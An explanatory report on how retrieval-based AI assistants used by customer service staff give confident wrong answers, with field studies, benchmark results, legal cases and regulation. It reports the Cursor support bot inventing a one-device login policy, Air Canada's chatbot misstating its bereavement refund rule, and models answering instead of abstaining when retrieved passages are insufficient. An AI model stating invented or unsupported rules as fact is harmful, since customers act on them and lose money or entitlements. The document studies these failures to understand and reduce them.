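# Confident wrong answers from document-grounded AI assistants used by customer service staff

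## What these assistants are and why service staff are given them

A document-grounded AI assistant is software that searches an organisation's own documents and uses what it finds to write an answer to a question. Service staff (call-centre workers, advisers and caseworkers who deal with customers or clients) use these assistants while a customer waits. The answer appears on their screen, often with a link to a source document, and they decide what to pass on. Organisations that use them include retailers, software companies, the American telecoms firm Comcast and the British charity Citizens Advice, whose advisers have a tool named Caddy.

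An assistant can give a wrong answer in the same official tone as a right one. Staff who know the rules well have a fair chance of noticing the error. Non-experts have less chance. They are either new to the job or generalists who cover so many subjects that they know few of them in depth. Even a generalist with twenty years of service may know little about the subject of a customer's question.

### From the customer's question to the reply

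Suppose a customer writes to a hardware shop: "I bought a petrol mower six weeks ago and it won't start. Can I have my money back?" The staff member who answers the chat started the job three weeks ago. Without an assistant, she would search the shop's knowledge base (the policies, articles and guidance that staff consult) by keyword and read the results while the customer waited. An assistant takes the question, usually along with the conversation so far, and drafts a reply.

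Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant document passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of the kind common in industry, with four stages: splitting, searching, ranking and writing.

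Before any customer gets in touch, software splits each document into passages short enough to search and compare. Where it makes the cuts matters a good deal. In one test document, a cut separated the sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform from the next sentence. The pipeline found the passage with the second sentence and replied that the documents did not specify the platform.

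For the search, an embedding model converts every passage and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software then looks for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(q, p) = q·p / (|q||p|), where q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. A value near 1 means the two texts are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

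*RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built for contact-centre staff at Home Depot, the American hardware chain, using 1,205 knowledge-base articles averaging about 134 words. The team set a similarity cut-off of 0.7 for the articles that the search returned. This would exclude nearly 99% of the articles returned for greetings and off-topic questions, but also about 11% of those returned for questions about company matters.

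Ranking is a second, slower step in which another model reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. The language model then receives the question, the top few passages and an instruction to answer from those passages alone. Models do not always follow this instruction, especially when the passages lack the answer.

The assistant can cite its sources because the software stores the title and location of each passage. The interface can list the documents that the search found, or the model can mark which passage it drew on for each sentence. In the mower case, the staff member might see a two-line reply and a link to "Returns and refunds". The link shows her where the rule comes from but doesn't confirm that it covers petrol mowers.

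### What the person in the middle adds

A chatbot answers the customer directly, while an assistant advises a member of staff who answers the customer. Some companies use both. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the after-sales service of Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. A customer there first meets a chatbot, which looks up the order history and offers solutions from a fixed set. If that fails, the chat can pass to a member of staff. In the paper's trial, some of these staff had an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. They could send the draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it. On an average day, a staff member with access sent an unchanged draft in about 22% of chats and an edited one in 7%.

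The staff member is there to supply what the software lacks. She can ask the customer about something the draft assumes, notice that the situation is unusual, consult a colleague or discard the draft. How much of this work she still does depends on the tool. At Minerva CQ, a company that sells assistants to contact centres, staff complained that the search returned useless articles. *Beyond-RAG* (Agrawal, Gummuluri and Spera, 2024) traced the problem to staff typing bare keywords, which gave the search too little context. The remedy was software that follows the conversation and proposes six fully worded questions, so the staff member picks one instead of putting the customer's problem into words herself. The answer comes either from a store of frequent questions that supervisors can correct or from a fresh RAG search.

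Staff also have to pick out the useful suggestions. *Supporting human operators during customer service interactions with agentic-RAG* (Barrionuevo-Valenzuela, Calderón-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts each message by topic, searches again if the passages it finds are not relevant, and then offers three to eight replies that the staff member can edit. The researchers tested it against a plain RAG system on 58 messages and graded the suggestions by hand. The prototype gave a higher share of appropriate suggestions on order problems (58% against 41%) but a lower share on general questions about the shop (32% against 56%). On subscriptions, 48% of its suggestions were inappropriate, meaning repetitive or of no help with the problem. A person using it would therefore have had to reject many suggestions, though the grades concern usefulness more than truth, and the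 knowledge base consisted of acted conversations instead of policies.

An expert can do that sifting quickly, but it is much harder for a non-expert, because she lacks the knowledge needed to judge the assistant's answer and turned to it for that knowledge.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the shop refunds most goods within 60 days but petrol machines only within 14, and the manufacturer repairs faulty machines free for a year. A question about the mower is then an edge case, meaning that its answer depends on an exception, a recent change, local practice or several rules at once. The assistant can get it wrong in at least four ways.

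| Kind of error | Example | Do the retrieved passages support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "We will collect the mower free of charge." No article mentions collection. | No |
| Misapplied rule | "You are within the 60-day refund period." The rule exists but does not cover petrol machines. | Yes, as a general rule |
| Outdated rule | "Petrol machines have a 90-day refund period." The shop shortened the period last spring and left the old article in place. | Yes |
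| Harmful omission | "The 14-day refund period has passed." The reply leaves out the free repair. | Yes |

Hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support, and most people who use the word have unsupported claims in mind. Of the four replies in the table, the unsupported claim is the only one that comparing the answer with its sources will reliably expose. An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every factual claim in it. The other three replies can pass that test, but the customer with the mower would still be misinformed or go without the repair.

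Researchers who evaluate these systems make the same distinction. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) counts an answer as fully grounded only when source evidence supports all its checkable claims, and notes that such an answer may still omit items the question asked for. *RAGentA* (2025) scores each answer separately for correctness, from −1 to 2, and for faithfulness to the retrieved documents, from −1 to 1. An answer with full marks for faithfulness can therefore score badly on correctness. A correct answer can also score badly on faithfulness when the model adds a true statement from its training that no retrieved passage contains.

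Outdated rules are a different problem, because the assistant can deliver one even when every stage of the pipeline works as intended. Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of error, including fabricated content, incomplete answers and misread passages, but deliberately leave out faults in the documents themselves. A team could address all sixteen and still have last year's refund period in its knowledge base.

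Omissions are hard to see because nothing on the screen is false. The clearest evidence comes from outside customer service. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of model replies to mental-health questions, found that omissions were more common than hallucinations, occurring at a rate of 13.2%. It describes omission as an often "silent" failure, in which the reply reads as coherent and kind but lacks, for instance, advice on where to turn in a crisis. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), on systems that answer questions about research papers, similarly concludes that small gaps can do as much harm as large ones because the answer looks complete.

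Automated checks can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions that a developer of clinical notes software had in live use for a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge was instructed not to flag information that came up in the consultation but was missing from the note, so a note could leave out a patient's allergy and still pass.

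### Why organisations adopt them

The usual reasons for giving service staff these assistants are time and staff turnover. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of one of the first large deployments, cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, that each departure costs $10,000 to $20,000, and that the average supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker performers. A tool that makes newcomers competent sooner saves money on both turnover and coaching.

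Waiting time also matters, sometimes more than accuracy. Veturi and colleagues tried a version of the Home Depot assistant in which the model decided when to search. It was 7% more accurate and hallucinated 13.5% less often, but the slowest 5% of its replies took about 4 seconds or longer, compared with 0.9 seconds for the simpler version, and the team judged that inconvenient in a live conversation. The simpler version still improved on the older system, which picked replies from past questions and answers. Human reviewers preferred the new suggestions 75% of the time and found them about 45% more accurate. These figures only compare the two systems, and the paper does not give the share of suggestions that were wrong.

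### The field study of 5,172 support workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 workers who gave technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most were in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because it had few trainers and a limited budget. Members of the same team therefore got access at different times, so the economists could compare workers who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. In the data, 1,636 of the workers used the assistant.

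Their model is yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ. Here y is the performance of worker i in month t, δ accounts for whatever affected everyone that month, α accounts for lasting differences between workers, X is length of service, ε is the remaining error, and β is the effect of having the assistant. The main measure of performance, customer problems resolved per hour, rose by 0.30 from an average of 1.97, or 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43 minutes. The share of chats resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction did not change noticeably.

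The effect varied widely with workers' skill and experience. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and people in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour. Workers with two months' service who used the assistant did as well as colleagues with more than six months' service who didn't. Those with over a year of service resolved no more problems per hour than before. The most skilled and most experienced workers became a little faster on some measures, but their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

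Managers chose who received the assistant and when, which could distort the comparison if they favoured certain workers. The economists addressed this by using the date a worker's team began using it, and the estimated gain was larger. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 workers received the assistant, gave results of similar size. The substantial gain for newcomers looks solid for this company, but it is less clear how far it carries over to current RAG assistants. The tool ran on a GPT model from before ChatGPT, which the vendor had trained further on past conversations. It suggested replies and linked to internal documents instead of composing an answer from retrieved passages.

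The Alibaba trial, which was randomised from the start, partly supports this account. It covered 5,940 staff with less than a year's service over four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8.2%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. It raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and did not change the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. The weakest staff gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.283 points and repeat contacts rose slightly. Ni and colleagues doubt that over-reliance (following the assistant when it is wrong) explains the decline, because these staff used and trusted the drafts least. They think it more likely that the tool disrupted how top performers divide their attention between simultaneous chats.

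Neither study checked whether individual answers were correct. In the American study, the software company used an algorithm to estimate each worker's monthly resolution rate from chat text and customers' later contacts. Under both this measure and Alibaba's three-day measure, a customer who accepted a wrong answer and never came back could count as a success.

The support work that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe illustrates the risk. When a customer cannot track employees' hours on business trips, the right reply depends on which version of the software they own. Premium customers have a fault that needs repair, while standard customers need to upgrade. A worker who tells a premium customer to upgrade has misapplied a rule, but may still close the chat quickly and politely.

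The company had two safeguards. The tool offered no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. This is a simple form of abstention, in which an assistant leaves the question to a person. Workers also followed only some of the suggestions, 38% on average, and had the final say over every message. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect this control to keep some incorrect suggestions away from customers, which is plausible. However, they did not measure how many it stopped, or whether the newcomers who gained most from the tool were good at spotting them.

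## Wrong answers that reached customers at Air Canada and Cursor

The two best-known wrong answers in customer service came from chatbots that replied to customers directly. As far as anyone knows, no staff member saw either answer before the customer did. The cases therefore show who bears the losses from a wrong answer and how it is discovered, but not whether service staff would have caught it.

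### A bereavement fare at Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the lower price by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", and according to that page, the policy did not apply to requests made after travel.

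These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Moffatt trusted the chatbot, bought an outbound ticket for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link and said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree, and Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer.

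Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the terms of its tariff ruled out the claim, and that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tariff argument failed because the airline never supplied the terms. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

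The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. This requires a customer to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the customer lost something as a result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and that the airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page, but could not explain why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable for the same reason. Moffatt also suffered a loss, having paid full price for a last-minute flight that Moffatt would not have taken without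 the chatbot's answer.

The award came to C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. Moffatt had claimed C$880, but taxes and airport charges would have applied to the cheaper tickets as well. (The decision also puts the total paid at C$1,630.36, although the two ticket prices add up to C$10 more.)

How the chatbot worked is unknown. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and the conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may have run on a human-written script. *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, nevertheless uses the case as an example of a system that produces a plausible answer when it lacks the correct one. Nothing in the decision supports that. The wrong sentence could equally have been an old rule that nobody had removed. *Moffatt* is therefore useful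 evidence about responsibility, but it provides little evidence about how language models fail.

The Air Canada decision also has limited legal reach. A legal commentary on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, notes that a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts. In *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha call the decision instructive but not binding in South Africa, where they report that no court has yet ruled on a chatbot's misstatement. Both commentaries still expect courts elsewhere to reason similarly, because the tribunal relied on long-standing principles rather than a special law for AI.

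### An invented rule at Cursor

The second case did involve AI, according to the company. Cursor is a coding tool made by the American startup Anysphere. In April 2025, some customers found that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported for *Fortune* that customers who asked about this received an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the technology site eWeek, the email also said that the product worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. A bug was the more likely cause, and the company was investigating one.

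The invented rule was plausible because it explained the logouts customers had asked about, and many software companies might have had a similar rule. It was plainly an unsupported claim, although Anysphere has not explained which documents, if any, the software searched before it wrote the email.

Customers shared the news on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some called the rule "asinine" and threatened to leave. Goldman reported a wave of cancellations but gave no number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, compiled from press reports, lists the cancellations only as reported. It also quotes a *New York Times* article that mentions several customers who received the false notice, so the software may have repeated the error before anyone at the company noticed.

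Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that customers could use the product on several machines. He apologised and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to eWeek, the company later began labelling AI-written replies. The labels make it clear that "Sam" is not a person, but they do not make its answers more accurate.

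There is no sign that anyone reviewed the email. Goldman wrote that there was "no human behind the support email", which is consistent with Truell's description of the bot as "front-line". Cursor did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment, so the evidence comes from Truell's posts and press reports.

A member of staff could have caught either answer, because the correct information was available in both companies. Air Canada employees later told Moffatt the real rule, and anyone who read the linked page would have seen the contradiction. At Cursor, a support worker who knew the subscription terms would have known that the device limit was made up. A worker in her first week would have had a harder time, because knowledge bases list the rules that exist, and few say that there is no limit on devices. She would have had to search, find nothing and trust that result over a confidently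 worded draft.

### When an employee passes on the answer

If the new staff member at the hardware shop passes on the assistant's misapplied 60-day refund rule to the customer with the broken mower, the shop has much the same responsibility to the customer as if a chatbot had sent the message. In common-law countries, employers are liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, which is called vicarious liability. Gluckstein's *AI Negligence*, a blog post by a Canadian law firm, cites this principle in response to any company that tries to blame the employee. Air Canada's argument would have been no more likely to succeed if a person had given the advice.

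The customer, however, has a stronger case that she reasonably relied on the answer if it came from a staff member. Someone who knows that she is talking to software may have to explain why she believed it. A customer who hears the answer from an employee usually does not know that software wrote it, and believing an employee about the employer's own refund policy is plainly reasonable. The employee's role may also help a customer who wants the company to keep its promise rather than just compensate her for a loss. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to honour a commitment if its own conduct led the customer to think that the speaker could make it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University journal, discusses how this doctrine might apply to chatbots, but courts are more used to applying it to people, such as an employee at a service desk.

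In *Moffatt*, the question of negligence concerned only the care Air Canada had taken over its chatbot. If an employee relays an AI assistant's wrong answer, a court can also ask whether she should have noticed the error, and whether her employer gave her the training and time to check. The organisation could point to her review as proof of care, but that would carry little weight if she was three weeks into the job and had two minutes per customer.

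Customers may find it harder to prove a wrong answer given by phone. Moffatt also telephoned Air Canada on 11 November 2022, and said that an employee quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that figure because the airline offered no evidence against it, but had no evidence of whether the employee had mentioned claiming the discount later. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but might have had no proof if the employee had given the same wrong advice over the phone. Many companies record calls, but they control the recordings.

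There appears to be no well-documented public case of a customer harmed because a staff member passed on an assistant's wrong answer. The nearest parallel involves lawyers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people respond to such errors, notes that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations. The courts treated these as failures to check and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. Like service staff, the lawyers stood between the software and the person who relied on its output, but lawyers owe a court a personal duty to verify what they file, and they have more time to do it. The cases suggest that an AI error is not excused because a person passed it on, but they do not show that a call-centre worker would be held liable.

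The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are easy to miss. The customer sees only the staff member, so a wrong answer looks like an ordinary human mistake. If the company finds out, it can refund the money and remind the employee of the rule without asking where the answer came from. If an assistant gave the same wrong reply to fifty staff members, their supervisors might record each case as a separate mistake.

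Many customers never learn that the answer was wrong. Moffatt found out because the chatbot promised a refund and the airline then refused to pay it. A customer who is wrongly told that she does not qualify for something has no later refusal to alert her, so she drops the matter. Her case may even count as resolved, as with the performance measures in the American and Alibaba studies. The Cursor error became public because many customers had the same problem at once and discussed it online. Questions about one person's benefits or one broken mower rarely prompt that kind of discussion, and the sums are often too small to justify a claim. Moffatt's dispute took 15 months from the first conversation to the award of C$812.02.

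### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Many organisations warn under the chat window that AI can make mistakes. There is a plausible legal argument that this protects them, because negligent misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance. In 2024 the technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI when you know that it can be unreliable. *Moffatt* did not settle the question. The decision mentions no warning on the chatbot, and the tribunal could not assess the contract terms because Air Canada had not produced them.

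A German court has since rejected a similar argument. *You can't blame the AI*, a consultant's commentary (Heaton, 2026), reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, but none of the cited sources supported the connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, and that Google was liable even if a careful reader could disprove them. In that case the people harmed were third parties described in the summaries, while in customer service it is the person who asked. A customer's knowledge that AI makes mistakes could therefore matter more than it did in Munich.

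The commentary on Mondaq takes a middle position, consistent with both rulings, that a disclaimer is one fact among several in deciding whether reliance was reasonable. A disclaimer carries some weight for a chatbot that gives office hours on a public page, but much less for one that operates inside a customer's account, greets her by name, states her payment deadline without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person. The company chose all those features, and each encourages the customer to believe the answer. The wording of the answer also matters, because a general warning does not cancel a specific, unqualified statement.

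To prevent harm, a disclaimer also has to change what people do, and Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. Insurers expect some claims to succeed. PYMNTS reports that in May 2025 Lloyd's of London launched a policy, through the startup Armilla, that covers businesses when a customer or third party sues over a faulty AI product.

When service staff relay the answer, the warning usually appears only on their screens, where the customer never sees it. It may then count against the organisation, as evidence that it knew the tool made mistakes and still let newcomers pass on its drafts unchecked. To warn the customer, staff would have to say that an AI wrote the answer and that they had not verified it. Few service departments would want staff to say this on a call, and staff who have time to say it may also have time to check the source.

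### The rules in late 2026

No rule in the United States, Britain or the European Union specifically covers service staff who pass on an assistant's answer, but several general rules apply to part of the problem.

In the United States, the most direct warning comes from FINRA, which supervises broker-dealers and included hallucinations in its 2026 oversight report. According to PYMNTS, FINRA defines them as cases in which a model generates inaccurate or misleading information and presents it as fact, and tells firms to develop procedures for AI that may act beyond what the user intended. The definition covers a misapplied rule, since it does not depend on whether a source document supports the statement. But FINRA has no authority over a retailer or a benefits office.

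In June 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, published a paper for banks and lenders on chatbots. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the agency listed inaccurate answers, failures to recognise that a customer is disputing a payment, and poor access to human help as recurring risks. The agency also said the paper created no obligations. The binding duties come from older rules that were not written with AI in mind but can make a wrong answer expensive. Regulation E, on electronic transfers, requires a bank to follow a set procedure once a customer gives proper notice of an error, and a phone call can be enough. If a customer reports a transfer she did not make, and a staff member reads out the assistant's draft advising her to contact the recipient but logs nothing, the bank may be in breach even though the draft contained nothing false.

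For credit, by contrast, Regulation Z generally requires written notice of a billing error to reach an address chosen by the lender within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. If a staff member relies on an assistant and assures a customer that her call has opened a dispute, the customer could miss that deadline. Both examples are edge cases in which the right answer depends on the type of account and how the complaint arrived.

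Britain relies on general consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading commercial practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches. The ban applies to what a business tells consumers, whether an employee wrote the misleading statement or copied it from an AI assistant.

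The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem of employees who pass an AI assistant's answers on to customers. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which would apply to an email from "Sam" but probably not to a conversation with an employee who has an assistant on her screen. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and remain aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, and raises it especially for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

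However, most customer-service assistants are not high-risk under the Act. The category covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions by public authorities on eligibility for essential benefits. It excludes a shop's refund assistant but probably includes a tool that assesses whether someone qualifies for housing support. An assistant that only explains the housing rules to a caseworker is harder to classify, because the Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

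Even for high-risk systems, these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4, on AI literacy, originally required every company that supplies or uses AI, high-risk or not, to take measures to give its staff sufficient knowledge of the systems they work with. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have replaced this duty with a task for governments and the Commission to encourage such training, so an employer needs to check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

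## What models do when the retrieved passages lack the answer

When a search returns the wrong passages, or only some of the right ones, the language model can decline to answer, but it often writes an answer from whatever it has.

### How a rule loses its exception

The hardware shop and the similarity scores below are invented. The shop's article "Returns and refunds" opens with "Return any item within 60 days and we will give you your money back." Much further down, under "Exceptions", one line reads "Petrol-engined machines: 14 days." At six weeks, the customer's petrol mower is past its refund period.

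The trouble starts when the software splits the article, putting the rule in one passage and the exception in another. The passage with the exception doesn't mention refunds or returns, because those words appear only in the article's title and opening.

The customer's question is about getting money back. The opening passage scores 0.84 for similarity, a passage on how the shop pays refunds scores 0.79, and one from another article, on starting a petrol mower, scores 0.76. The passage with the exception scores 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.7, the value the Home Depot team chose, excludes it. The ranking model cannot restore that passage because it only reorders what the search returned.

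The language model now has three passages and an instruction to use only those. Six weeks is less than 60 days, so the model writes, "Yes, you are within our 60-day refund period." The interface adds a link to "Returns and refunds".

This misapplied rule is hard to catch because the link leads to a real, current page, and a reader would find the exception only further down. Nothing in the three passages suggests an exception, so even a very cautious model would have had little reason to abstain.

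*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG designs, traces this weakness to the fixed order of the standard pipeline. The pipeline searches once, using the customer's wording, before the model starts working on the question. A passage the answer depends on may have little in common with that wording, so the search can miss it, and the model cannot search again while writing its reply.

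### Old articles, missing facts and near misses

A different error can occur if the shop's old article, with its 90-day period for petrol machines, is still in the knowledge base. Cosine similarity compares meaning, not dates, so the old article may well score higher than the new one. If the search returns both, the model has to choose between 90 days and 14, perhaps with no date in either text.

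Public information goes out of date in the same way. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of asking how many food allergens American labels must declare. The answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023. An assistant that found a page from 2022 would answer eight and cite the page accurately.

Sometimes only the customer knows the missing fact. If the customer writes "mower" and leaves out "petrol", the correct period could be 60 days or 14, and somebody has to ask because searching the knowledge base won't settle it. An assistant that assumes an electric mower will be right for some customers and wrong for others, and its reply may not mention the assumption.

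A near miss is a passage on the right subject that does not answer the question. One of Rashtchian and Juan's examples is a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs would score well on similarity but does not name the laboratory.

When the retrieved passages lack the answer, the model may answer from what it learned in training. The promise to collect the mower for free could arise this way, because many shops offer collection.

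### With good passages, bad passages and none

Rashtchian and Juan's work on near misses comes from a larger Google study, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which asked whether RAG errors arise because models misuse good passages or because the passages lack the answer. The study defines retrieved passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages do not qualify. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

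A′ does not have to be true, because Joren and colleagues wanted a test that works before anyone knows the right answer. In customer service, a general rule without its exception can therefore count as sufficient, and so can an outdated article. An old and a new article together do not count as sufficient if they contradict each other and nothing shows which applies.

The main experiments used 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, which often require facts from several passages. A language model judged each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. The tested models date from 2024, so their exact rates are out of date.

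Adding passages generally raised the share of correct answers but made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini's 100% rate comes from FreshQA, where abstaining without a source is often sensible.

A fall in abstentions is welcome if correct answers replace them, as they mostly did with Mistral 7B, a small open model. On the Musique benchmark, adding passages cut its abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, while correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8% and wrong ones fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. Wrong answers become more common when the passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, Google's open model, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no passages and 66.1%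 when given insufficient ones. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because questions for which a search finds too little also tend to be harder.

Joren and colleagues also tested five models on a smaller set of difficult questions for which people, not software, had judged whether the passages were sufficient.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
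|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude made the fewest errors when the passages were sufficient, but was wrong more than a third of the time when they were not. An organisation that tests an assistant only on questions its knowledge base answers well could therefore greatly underestimate the assistant's error rate. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 115 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

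On the larger datasets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and others the model could answer from its training. Neither guessing nor training helps much with a shop's own refund periods, which a model is unlikely to have learned. The correct rates of around 10% in the table are probably a better guide to how often models would be right about company rules.

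A useless passage can make a model less likely to abstain. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise the model's confidence. It is also easier to build a plausible answer from a passage that contains names, numbers and the vocabulary of the question. For example, if a question about mowers retrieves a passage about refunds for cancelled orders, the model can use the number of days from that passage in its answer.

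### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested what happens when a passage is wrong but the model learned the right answer in training. They gave six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, with passages in which they had altered the answer. The models replaced a correct answer with the altered one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered value was far from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer.

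A customer service assistant is normally right to follow the passage, because the shop's documents are the authority on its refunds. But a model that sets aside its training to follow a current rule will also do so to follow an outdated one. Outdated rules tend to look reasonable because they were once correct, and *ClashEval* found that models resist only the more absurd values well. The models in this experiment are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

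### Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

Some vendors have claimed that searching trusted documents solves the problem. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim on commercial tools for lawyers. They wrote 202 questions, including general research questions, questions about a particular jurisdiction or period, questions with a false premise and requests for simple facts. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4 without a legal database.

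The researchers coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct answers. They called an answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support its claim, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for a key claim. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. This definition covers more than invented case names and is closer to what would harm a client.

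Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33% and GPT-4 on about 43%. Search reduced hallucinations but did not bring the rate near zero. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, so tools with similar hallucination rates can differ greatly in usefulness.

In one error, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A working link to the case that created the test would not have exposed the mistake, because the case is real and a legal database has good reason to keep it. Magesh and colleagues chose many questions because they were hard, so the rates do not represent everyday legal work, and the vendors have changed their products since. The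 study is still useful as an independent test of paid tools whose documents are professionally maintained, to a standard few shops or benefits offices can match.

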